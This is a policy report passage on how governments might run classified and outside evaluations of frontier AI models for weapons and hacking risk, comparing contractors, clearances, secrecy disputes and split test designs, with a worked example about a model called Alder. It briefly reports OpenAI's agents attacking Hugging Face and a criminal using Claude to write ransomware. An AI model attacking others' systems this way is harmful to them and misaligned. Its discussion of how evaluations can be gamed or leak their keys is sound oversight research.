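The tested firm pays for the test, so the regulators have written rules to stop it from influencing the results. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires both companies the firm hires to be accredited and to employ people with specified qualifications. They must report a firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of the test, warns its defenders or presses for a flattering result. The firm must report any tester who tries to manipulate the process. The regulators also supply template contract clauses that entitle them to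 see draft reports as well as final ones, so a firm that persuades the testers to soften a finding risks leaving evidence of it.

In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), regulators also strongly encourage firms to use a different provider each time and say they will look into cases where a firm has not. The Bank does this because it does not want the sector to rely too heavily on one provider, and because different testers use different methods. Both reasons would apply to AI developers. A team that tests every version of Claude or GPT in the same way may keep missing the same things.

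The tests find real problems. In 13 assessments in 2025, the simulated attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The regulators still reported basic faults such as unpatched systems, weak passwords and staff who fell for fraudulent messages. The figures don't measure how many weaknesses the testers missed, but they are better public evidence that private testers are useful than anything available for CHECK.

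CBEST is slow, though. The Bank's indicative timetable allows about 6 weeks for setup, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for the attack and 4 for closing, a total of 34 weeks, but the average project takes about 9 to 12 months. The attack phase alone is more than three times as long as the 30 days allowed for government testing under the American cyber framework. Choosing and hiring the companies takes up much of the setup time, and an AI scheme could save that time by using standing contracts.

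CBEST also relies mostly on intelligence that private companies can gather lawfully. The Bank acknowledges that real attackers have more time and fewer scruples, and that it is hard to learn about a firm's internal networks by legal and ethical means. To make up for this, the firm gives the testers information about itself. An AI developer could similarly give testers a version of its model without safeguards, but it cannot supply an intelligence agency's knowledge of who might misuse the model.

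### The European Commission's contract

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced AI models, has hired contractors without announcing a clearance requirement. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission said it needed contractors to help assess the risks of these models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. As in the United States, officials make the decision using evidence that contractors supply.

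The Commission opened the competition in May 2025, with a budget of about 9 million euros split into six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). One lot covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The others cover hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it had won the weapons lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risks. Their subcontractors are the research group GovAI, the consultancy Nemesys Insights, and Equistamp, which builds evaluations. Over three years, the consortium is to hold workshops with the AI Office, propose risk thresholds, test models, and report on new developments.

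SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt its virology test, write new tests for threats that existing ones miss and compare models with human experts. It calls this its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre. Neither FAR.AI nor SecureBio mentioned clearances or classified material when they announced the European award. The Commission may have set confidentiality terms that they did not describe. But the Commission could not have offered them the most sensitive nuclear knowledge, because France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons and does not share their designs with Brussels.

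The European contract is good evidence that a government can buy weapons-related AI testing from specialist non-profits. All of the consortium's known test material is unclassified, so its tests will miss the same things as other unclassified proxies. The AI Office would still have to ask a member state's intelligence service whether a finding matches a real threat.

The money is modest too. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post encouraging groups to bid, lists 1.2 million euros for the lot on wider social risks and 1.08 million for the software. If the other four lots split the remainder equally, each would get 1.7 million euros, or about 570,000 a year. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year per technical specialist in the United States, that would pay for fewer than two people, and six organisations have to share the work.

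Some members also work for the developers. SecureBio does narrow reviews for Anthropic, and Nemesys Insights helped write the marking guide for Reflection AI's trial with its model Beam. The Commission may ask the consortium to test those companies' models. Excluding every group with such ties would be a mistake, because few people can write a good virology test for an AI model and developers have already hired many of them. The Commission could instead require members to disclose income from developers and bar them from testing recent clients' models.

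### Contractors on five tests

A good replacement for an outside evaluator would need access to classified information, skill in testing AI, independence from both the government and developers, freedom to publish, and speed. The table rates three kinds of contractor and an independent non-profit on these criteria. The ratings are rough judgements from the public record.

| | Weapons laboratory | RAND or MITRE | Commercial firm such as Scale | Non-profit such as METR |
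|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Best, including Restricted Data | Good, in its sponsors' fields | Only what a contract requires | None publicly known |
| AI testing skill | Strong in science, less proven with chatbots | Some specialist teams | Strong in building tests | Strong |
| Independence from government | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate, if it has other customers | High |
| Independence from developers | Moderate, since developers are research partners | Fairly high | Low | Moderate, since developers control access |
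| Freedom to publish | After government review | After sponsors' review for government work | After government review for classified work | High, apart from developers' redactions |
| Speed on a classified test | Fast under an existing contract | Fast under an existing contract | Fast under an existing contract | Slow, because staff need clearances first |

No organisation does well on every measure. Those with the best access to secrets depend most on the government, and METR, which can publish most freely, has no known access to classified material. A government could improve the contractors' AI skill fairly easily, for example by pairing a Livermore chemist who knows the correct answers with a Scale engineer who knows how to draw out a model's full ability. Independence and publication are harder to fix, because the contract itself limits both.

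Suppose a testing firm earns $30 million a year. Half comes from one intelligence agency, which also sponsors the firm's facility clearance. Another $9 million comes from AI developers who buy training data and safety tests, and the rest comes from ordinary businesses. The agency pays the firm $500,000 to run a classified chemistry test on a model whose developer pays the firm $3 million a year.

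The firm's testers find that the model can help with a step that the agency had thought too difficult for the model. If a harsh report makes the developer 17 percentage points more likely to hire another firm, the testing firm's expected loss from one year's sales is slightly more than the whole fee for the test. That incentive can affect the result without anyone lying. A manager who doesn't want to upset the developer can decide that 200 prompts are enough, when another 100 would have shown that the model gives the same help reliably.

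The agency can also influence the firm's findings. It may want a reassuring answer because its own analysts already use the model, or a frightening one because it wants more money for testing. The firm cannot easily take its clearance to another customer. If the agency ends the contract and nobody else has classified work for the firm, the firm no longer needs its clearance and its cleared staff lose their access.

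Finally, the firm cannot freely publish what it found. Under the federal rule for contractors, it may not release even unclassified information about a classified contract until the government has reviewed it. MITRE's published papers typically carry a case number showing that they went through a release review. Reviewers are supposed to look for information that would do harm, but a firm still has to ask its sponsor's permission to publish a result that embarrasses the sponsor. METR could say where Anthropic's redactions mattered, but a contractor may not be free to reveal even that a test took place.

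President Trump gave agencies another source of leverage in the memorandum NSPM-11. According to the text published by the White House, he told them to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing arrangements, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. If a developer fell out with the administration, a classified test of its model could depend on one of these temporary exceptions. The policies bar companies from being able to disable AI systems that the military relies on, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily lead to terminated contracts.

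Contractors have a large speed advantage only once a contract exists. FAR.AI announced its European award nine months after the Commission opened the competition, which is longer than the average 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. If an American agency waited for a new model before looking for a contractor, the model would probably be released publicly before the contract was in place. With a standing contract, the agency could send a laboratory or firm a new task within days.

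### The contractors' reply

Scale argues that developers have too much control over what governments know. When Anthropic and OpenAI released models with advanced hacking abilities in the spring of 2026, they decided who got early access. Scale thinks the government should name the dangers that worry it most and commission tests for them before an emergency. Third-party evaluators would then build and run the tests, developers would give access under agreements, and officials would interpret the results. Scale says this needs no new law or agency.

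Scale has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the service, but it is right about several things. The government can start with the contracts it has. A firm that builds tests for many customers spreads its costs and keeps specialists employed between government projects. The government would also be "at both ends" of the process, so the contractor would not decide what counts as dangerous.

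Contractors can also argue that publication limits come from the classified information itself and would apply to anyone who saw it. If METR's staff got clearances and read a classified answer key, they too would have to submit papers about it for review. Replacing Scale with METR would therefore leave a classified result secret and change only whose reputation stood behind the short statement that officials approved for release. That could still be valuable, since METR has publicly criticised the companies it evaluates and readers have some reason to believe it would resign from a test it thought officials were misrepresenting.

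In the contractors' view, independence from the government matters less than independence from the developer, because the developer is the one under test. This argument is persuasive when an agency has no other interest in the model. It is much weaker when the agency is also a customer, as the NSA was with Mythos, or when officials are in a public dispute with the developer. A test by the agency's own contractor would resolve little in those cases.

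Whether a contractor is independent of AI developers depends on the firm. Federal procurement rules require officials to look for conflicts of interest and to avoid or reduce them, so an agency could bar Scale from testing a customer's model. But in June 2025 Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale might write excellent chemistry questions and still be the wrong firm to tell the government whether a Meta model is safe. It would also have a conflict of interest when testing models from Meta's competitors.

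Scale also wants the United States to be able to assess a new Chinese model within days of its release. A contractor could start without the developer's permission if the model is open, and would probably not have the Chinese company as a customer. But its American customers might welcome a finding that a cheap foreign competitor is dangerous. Officials could check for bias by giving the same secret questions to a second contractor and comparing the scores.

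### Clearing individuals

Agencies could also clear a few outside experts without clearing their employers. A biologist from a non-profit could read a classified report and help write questions at a government office, then return to her own workplace without taking any classified material. Her employer would not need secure rooms or a review of its foreign funding. In the earlier rough estimate of the cleared pool, the number of willing American evaluators fell from 75 to 25 because employers had difficulty getting a sponsor and passing the ownership rules. Clearing people individually could recover many of the other 50, provided that agencies agreed to sponsor them.

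The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for people in private industry who need to hear about threats, such as a security manager at an electricity company. An agency can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for up to two years at a time under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. But a borrowed evaluator works under the agency's direction, so although she is formally an outsider, she is not independent of the agency during that time.

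JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, is a closer match. Its members have had clearances and advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960, usually in summer studies. They choose their own new members, which protects them from officials who would prefer more agreeable advisers. But JASON depends on a government contract, and when the Pentagon declined to renew it in 2019, the group might have closed if the NNSA had not stepped in. A standing panel of AI evaluators could also choose its own members, and would do better if several agencies shared the cost.

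In June 2026, President Trump ordered something that could become such a panel. In NSPM-11, he gave the head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government who would help federal agencies "as needed". The deadline was 3 October. There has been no prominent announcement that the reserve exists, though starting work on a plan could have been enough to meet the deadline.

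The White House described the reserve's members as "top non-governmental experts". The public text does not specify whether they will get clearances, who will pay them, what they may publish or whether they will test commercial models. Lawyers writing for Mondaq noted that the government has not explained how it will create the reserve. They asked on what terms officials would get access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge, and whether firms that want military or intelligence contracts would come to be expected to take part.

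Who belongs to the reserve will matter a lot if officials use it to test models. Many of the leading AI experts outside government work for the developers. Suppose the reserve has 100 members, including 10 from each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. To test one company's model, officials would have to exclude its 10 employees and would have good reason to exclude the 50 who work for its competitors. Of the remaining 40, perhaps a quarter would know enough about the relevant weapon, and some of those 10 would be busy.

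The government could build a reserve of cleared testers by recruiting heavily from universities and non-profits and clearing people before a model arrives. It could also publish the members' names and employers, let them choose which models to examine, and let each say publicly whether they agree with the government's conclusion. Without such rights, members would be skilled temporary government staff.

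Even a well-designed reserve would affect the groups that lend it people. If one member of a six-person team has read the classified answer key, she cannot tell the other five why a particular reply alarmed her. She may not even be free to suggest more tests on that subject, since the suggestion could reveal what is in the key. People with access to sensitive compartmented information also normally sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for review. A non-profit that lends its best biologist to a classified test could find a year later that she cannot work on the paper it most wants her to write.

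## Arguments over secrecy, and designs that split the work

A government can divide a classified test of an AI model so that cleared staff do the secret parts and outsiders do the rest. Researchers have proposed rules for dividing the work. People also disagree about whether the US government's tests need as much secrecy as they have, and that dispute reached a federal court in September 2026.

### Lessons from nine other industries

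Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in industries that already have auditors. Their nine cases include the certification of airliners, the authorisation of radio devices, cyber security at nuclear power plants and the audit of companies' annual reports. For each case they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks for aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only assesses the auditors.

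They used these patterns to build a three-step rule for AI. A policymaker first judges how critical an audit is, based on how sensitive the information is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, how uncertain the risk is and how much harm a failure could do to other people. If the audit is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If it is less critical, efficiency matters more, so the policymaker asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them. Finally, the policymaker matches auditors to the parts of an AI evaluation.

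Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. They think a private market under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of a developer's management and security. They revised the paper in August 2025 under the title *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*.

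The evidence for the criticality step is a pattern across nine industries. Stein and colleagues scored each one on at least six conditions, using rough measures such as the number of Google News results for public concern. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of sensitive information from that of the other conditions. For example, governments may supervise aircraft closely because crashes kill people, or because checking a wing is expensive. The researchers acknowledge that they describe what governments do, without measuring whether the audits work or showing what causes the pattern.

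The study also covered only civilian audits, which leaves out the closest comparison. Information about nuclear weapons is about as sensitive as any, yet contractors' employees design American warheads. In Britain's CBEST scheme, private testers attack banks' live systems under regulators' supervision. Sensitive information is a good reason for a government to control who does a test, but a weaker reason to have its own employees do it.

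Sensitive information includes both trade secrets and national security secrets, which can call for different evaluators. An AI developer worried about its trade secrets may prefer a small firm bound by a contract over an agency that works with ten other developers. But an agency with weapons secrets cannot use that firm unless the firm has a clearance.

A shortage of staff complicates the efficiency step. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States could need hundreds of employees for this work, though they call the figure a rough first approximation. The US testing centre's budget would pay for only a fraction of that staff. They answer that public bodies can build expertise by doing audits, and UK AISI is evidence that this is possible. But the rule does not specify who should run a critical test this year if the right body cannot.

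The matching step partly sorts tests by how deeply evaluators can see into a model, which is a poor guide to how much secrecy a test needs. A weapons physicist who types questions into Claude and reads the replies has only black-box access, but she needs a clearance to use a classified answer key. METR's staff inside Anthropic see far more of the company's systems and need no clearance. A policymaker who applied the criticality step carefully would keep the physicist's test under government control, but one who went straight to the recommendation on black-box tests might give it to a private firm.

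### Clearances as one criterion among several

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) deal directly with clearances in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They describe four ways to develop a test. A government institute can do it alone or with contractors, outside groups can do it with grants, or the AI company can do it. Under their approach, a policymaker first finds out who is capable of developing the test, then chooses the most suitable developer, considering speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the test was bad.

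The ability to get clearances affects who can test AI models, but Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how often a test needs them. Much of the work on biological risk doesn't require clearances, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems.

They work through three examples. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons might need classified data and deep access to the model, so they recommend that government bodies develop it in-house. They recommend publicly funding several outside groups to run trials of whether a model helps people by providing public information about biology. They recommend the same for black-box tests of hacking, since much of the information needed is not classified.

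American policy on hacking tests has since moved away from the proposal by relying on a classified benchmark, although UK AISI's published work on simulated networks supports the view that much of this testing can be open. Practice in biology has been closer to the proposal. Outside researchers ran the Boston laboratory trial, and the European Commission hired non-profits to write and run tests.

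In the United States, contractors run the weapons laboratories, and their staff use Restricted Data every day. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore overstate the American case when they write in the memo that private bodies cannot develop tests from the most sensitive material in some areas of national security, although they add that this may depend on the country.

Some of the people who wrote the memo worked for groups that could receive the grants, including SecureBio and Apollo Research, so their support for public funding is unsurprising. The memo also raises a problem for outside groups, because evaluators may need to know a lot about how a test was built before they can interpret its results accurately. The more people a government divides a test among, the less each of them knows about the whole.

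### What 39 experts can establish

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied what could go wrong when a developer gives outsiders access to its model. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the study in May, and Google supported the project. The researchers consulted 39 experts and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants included evaluators, security specialists and people from government and AI companies.

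The researchers matched types of access with risks such as theft and tampering, and rated most combinations high, medium or low. They found permission to change a model's internals the riskiest. Asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results were the least risky overall, though they rated the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high. They cite Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, after which the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

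The study suggests, among other controls, giving evaluators different levels of access depending on their clearance or the scope of their work. It makes this the developer's responsibility, which is reasonable for a company's own vetting, but no developer can grant a government clearance. The study excludes testing by government regulators. For classified testing, it is mainly useful for showing what would worry a developer if a national laboratory asked for a copy of the developer's model weights.

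Workshops like these are good for gathering concerns and agreeing on terms. Evaluators know what access they need, and a company's security staff know which requests would alarm them. A list that both sides accept could shorten negotiations.

Workshops cannot establish how often things go wrong. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples did not happen during evaluations, such as the case of a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware. The 39 experts' views are also not independent, since many of them will have read the same papers and heard about the same leaks.

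A record of past evaluations would be better evidence. If outsiders had worked with developers' weights on 60 occasions without a leak, the true rate of leaks would probably be below 5 per cent. Developers could publish such a count without revealing anything about their models.

### Critics and defenders of secret thresholds

Merve Hickok, who leads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that almost nobody outside the government will be able to check the secret threshold for hacking ability that Executive Order 14409 calls for. She pointed out that academics, journalists and small AI companies cannot learn what it is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give GAO a role. Even the people who built a model may not learn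 how it scored if they lack clearances.

She does accept one reason for secrecy, which is that adversaries could use the benchmark to work out which attacks the government can detect.

Her point about Congress needs qualifying, because some members can ask questions. Senator Mark Warner, for example, learned of the classified test of Mythos from the head of the NSA. But these members cannot easily share the answers with voters or with an independent expert who might notice a mistake.

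A more practical problem is that many of a model's developers may lack clearances. Suppose 300 engineers work on a model and four have clearances. The NSA tells the four that the model is unusually good at one kind of attack, and that the details are secret. Those four cannot tell their colleagues which behaviour to train away, so the company may block the whole subject instead. Legitimate security researchers would then lose a useful tool.

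De Mooy thinks it is reasonable for a government to review powerful models before release, and she accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she wants officials to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA's director decides. The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned that the director both helps set the standard and judges models against it.

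Reed Albergotti, who writes about technology for the news site Semafor, is less worried about the secrecy. He thinks the review is really meant to give the government a head start on what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. He doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe, so he thinks critics are wrong to suspect officials of concealing a finished safety test, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He concedes that a secret process does not inspire confidence, and notes that nobody tests medicines or cars this way.

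Albergotti's argument justifies hiding what the NSA learns about a model, but not the rules of the review, because officials also use the review to influence who gets a model and when. A company waiting for permission to give its customers a product has a fair claim to know how the process works, even if it never sees the test questions. If the process is as undeveloped as he suggests, publishing it would reveal little.

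### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The procedure for reviewing models is not classified. In August, a White House official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over the limits of government power, requested the records from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), the group asked first for the complete text of the framework. It also asked who takes part and what legal authority the government relies on. On 17 August, one of the White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, said it needed more than 20 days because it had limited resources.

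Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked the court to make the agencies list and justify each item they withheld. Its *Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sought the records before 30 September, when legal protections that support a related programme for sharing software flaws were due to expire.

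Part of the complaint concerns outside evaluators. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company and independent investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argued that the people working to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review tests for the same failure. They could waste months duplicating a government test, or leave something untested because they wrongly assume officials have covered it.

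The government soon released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reported on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything. He learned little from the pages except that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lawyer told him she expected to agree a schedule for further releases very soon.

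The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October officials refused to release the framework, and it does not appear to have become public since. Hickok had predicted in June that freedom of information requests would not reveal the benchmarking criteria or results. The agencies have gone further by withholding an unclassified procedure that the plaintiffs had separated from the secret parts. Declassifying more material would not solve this problem, because an agency can refuse to publish a document that was never classified.

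### Ways to divide a secret test

De Mooy uses export controls as a model for publishing a threshold while keeping the methods secret. The government has long published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can work out their obligations, but has kept its own assessment methods secret. This works well for encryption because a company can check the length of its own key. It is harder to do for an AI model's hacking ability, which a company can only measure by testing.

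A regulator could instead use the amount of computing that went into training, which a developer knows in advance. An earlier American threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would use such a figure only to decide which models deserve a closer look, because developers can stay just below it or improve a model after training with little extra computing. Methods also become more efficient. If the computing needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the American threshold.

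Another design lets outsiders run a test while the government keeps the answer key. The questions must be unclassified, as the example prompts in the NNSA's work with Anthropic presumably were. The outside evaluator collects the model's replies, and cleared specialists mark them. But the marks can give the key away. If a test had 20 questions with four options each, and the specialists said which answers were right, an evaluator could learn the whole key in three rounds by submitting A for every question, then B, then C. Telling her only whether the model passed would be safer, because each submission would reveal at most one yes or no, but she could no longer see where the model did well.

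Hardware might let developers and evaluators keep their material private from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to keep evaluators' tests private from developers, and explores cryptography and special hardware as remedies. For example, a sealed part of a computer chip could run the model on the test questions and release only a score, without showing either side the other's material. Officials would still have to approve the equipment for classified information.

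An agency could let a cleared evaluator from a non-profit watch a classified test without writing or marking any of it. Beforehand, they would agree on three statements she could publish if she believed them. These would say that the testers followed their plan, that they had enough time, and that the official summary is accurate. If she published only two, readers would suspect a problem with the third, so many agencies would hesitate to sign such an agreement.

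The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards and cleared agencies keep the final decision. It names four centres, including MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers' money. But the Pentagon also oversees the NSA, and the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. The assessors would therefore be much less independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking than of the developers.

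Unclassified summaries are the easiest option. De Mooy wants figures published at least once a year on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. She would allow secrecy for technical findings but not for the existence, length or outcome of a review. Outsiders could then compare the outcomes with public test scores, though they would still be relying on the agency's account of its own work.

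Inspectors and courts can force an agency to explain itself. De Mooy suggests that officials who fail to report should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, a government watchdog. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and release by default when the deadline passes. An inspector general's cleared staff could check whether the NSA followed its own rules, but they might not notice a badly written test.

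Courts are slower. Protect Democracy waited 84 days between its first request and the refusal to release the framework, nearly three times the 30 days that the government may spend on a model. Courts can do much more when officials use a legal power such as an export control, which a developer can challenge directly, than when a company goes along with a voluntary process because it fears the alternative.

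### One model in a split test

Suppose a developer has finished an AI model called Alder, and officials have 30 days to find out whether it could help a small group with little training make a chemical weapon. The table shows one way to divide the work using several of these designs.

| Part of the evaluation | Who does it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Homeland Security analysts, using a secret report on why past groups failed | A one-page unclassified version |
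| Tasks | A non-profit writes 200 questions from published chemistry; a national laboratory writes 40 secret ones | The subjects of the 200 questions, and the fact that there are 40 more |
| Marking | Each organisation marks its own questions | The non-profit's marking method |
| Access | The developer gives both organisations the same version of Alder without safeguards; the laboratory runs its copy on classified computers | A statement that the two versions match |
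| Write-up | The non-profit publishes its score; officials publish a short summary and decide what to do; a cleared observer comments | All three documents, but not the full classified report |

Alder answers 150 of the non-profit's 200 questions correctly. On the laboratory's test, which has a threshold of 16, it answers 13 of 40 correctly. Officials announce that Alder is below the threshold, and the observer confirms that the laboratory followed its plan.

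The announcement sounds more certain than it should. A score of 13 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 20 to 48 per cent, a range that includes the 40 per cent threshold. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent would still score below the threshold about one time in five. Officials could reduce the uncertainty with more secret questions, but few chemists are both qualified and cleared to write them.

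The two teams may also have differed in testing skill. Suppose Alder answered 120 questions correctly with the non-profit's first prompts and 150 with better prompts in the second week. The laboratory had used standard prompts and finished in the first week. If better prompts had raised Alder's score on the secret questions by the same proportion, it would have answered about 16 correctly and reached the threshold.

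The split design makes this mistake fairly easy to prevent, because unclassified information can move freely into the laboratory and the non-profit can hand over its prompts. The testers would adjust the prompts on public questions and score the model on secret ones. This also avoids an error that the AI Security Institute warns about, in which testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring and so overestimate the model's abilities.

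The laboratory cannot share information as easily with the non-profit. If it noticed that Alder was strong on one step, it could not ask the non-profit for more questions about that step, because the request might reveal what is in the secret report. The non-profit might therefore write half its 200 questions about steps that have never stopped anyone.

The teams may not have time to learn from each other anyway. UK AISI estimates that a light round of automated testing takes one to two weeks, a standard round another one to two, and a deep one several weeks. If the laboratory waited for the non-profit's results, it could easily run past the 30 days. If both started on the first day, the laboratory would have to set aside time for a second run with the better prompts.

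Readers would also see a score of 75 per cent next to an official assurance that the model is below the threshold. The non-profit could not explain the apparent conflict, and the laboratory would not be allowed to. The observer might understand it, since she would have seen both tests, but her three approved statements do not cover it. She would need permission to publish a fourth, such as "The public test includes many steps that matter less than the secret ones."

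The most serious failure would happen before anyone asked Alder a question. Suppose the secret report is wrong about why past groups failed, because the analysts' source was guessing. The laboratory would test the wrong step, and the one-page summary would mislead the non-profit too. The observer could truthfully report that both teams had followed their plans, and an inspector would find that everybody had obeyed the rules. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to read the original report, know enough chemistry to doubt it, and be free to tell the analysts they were wrong.
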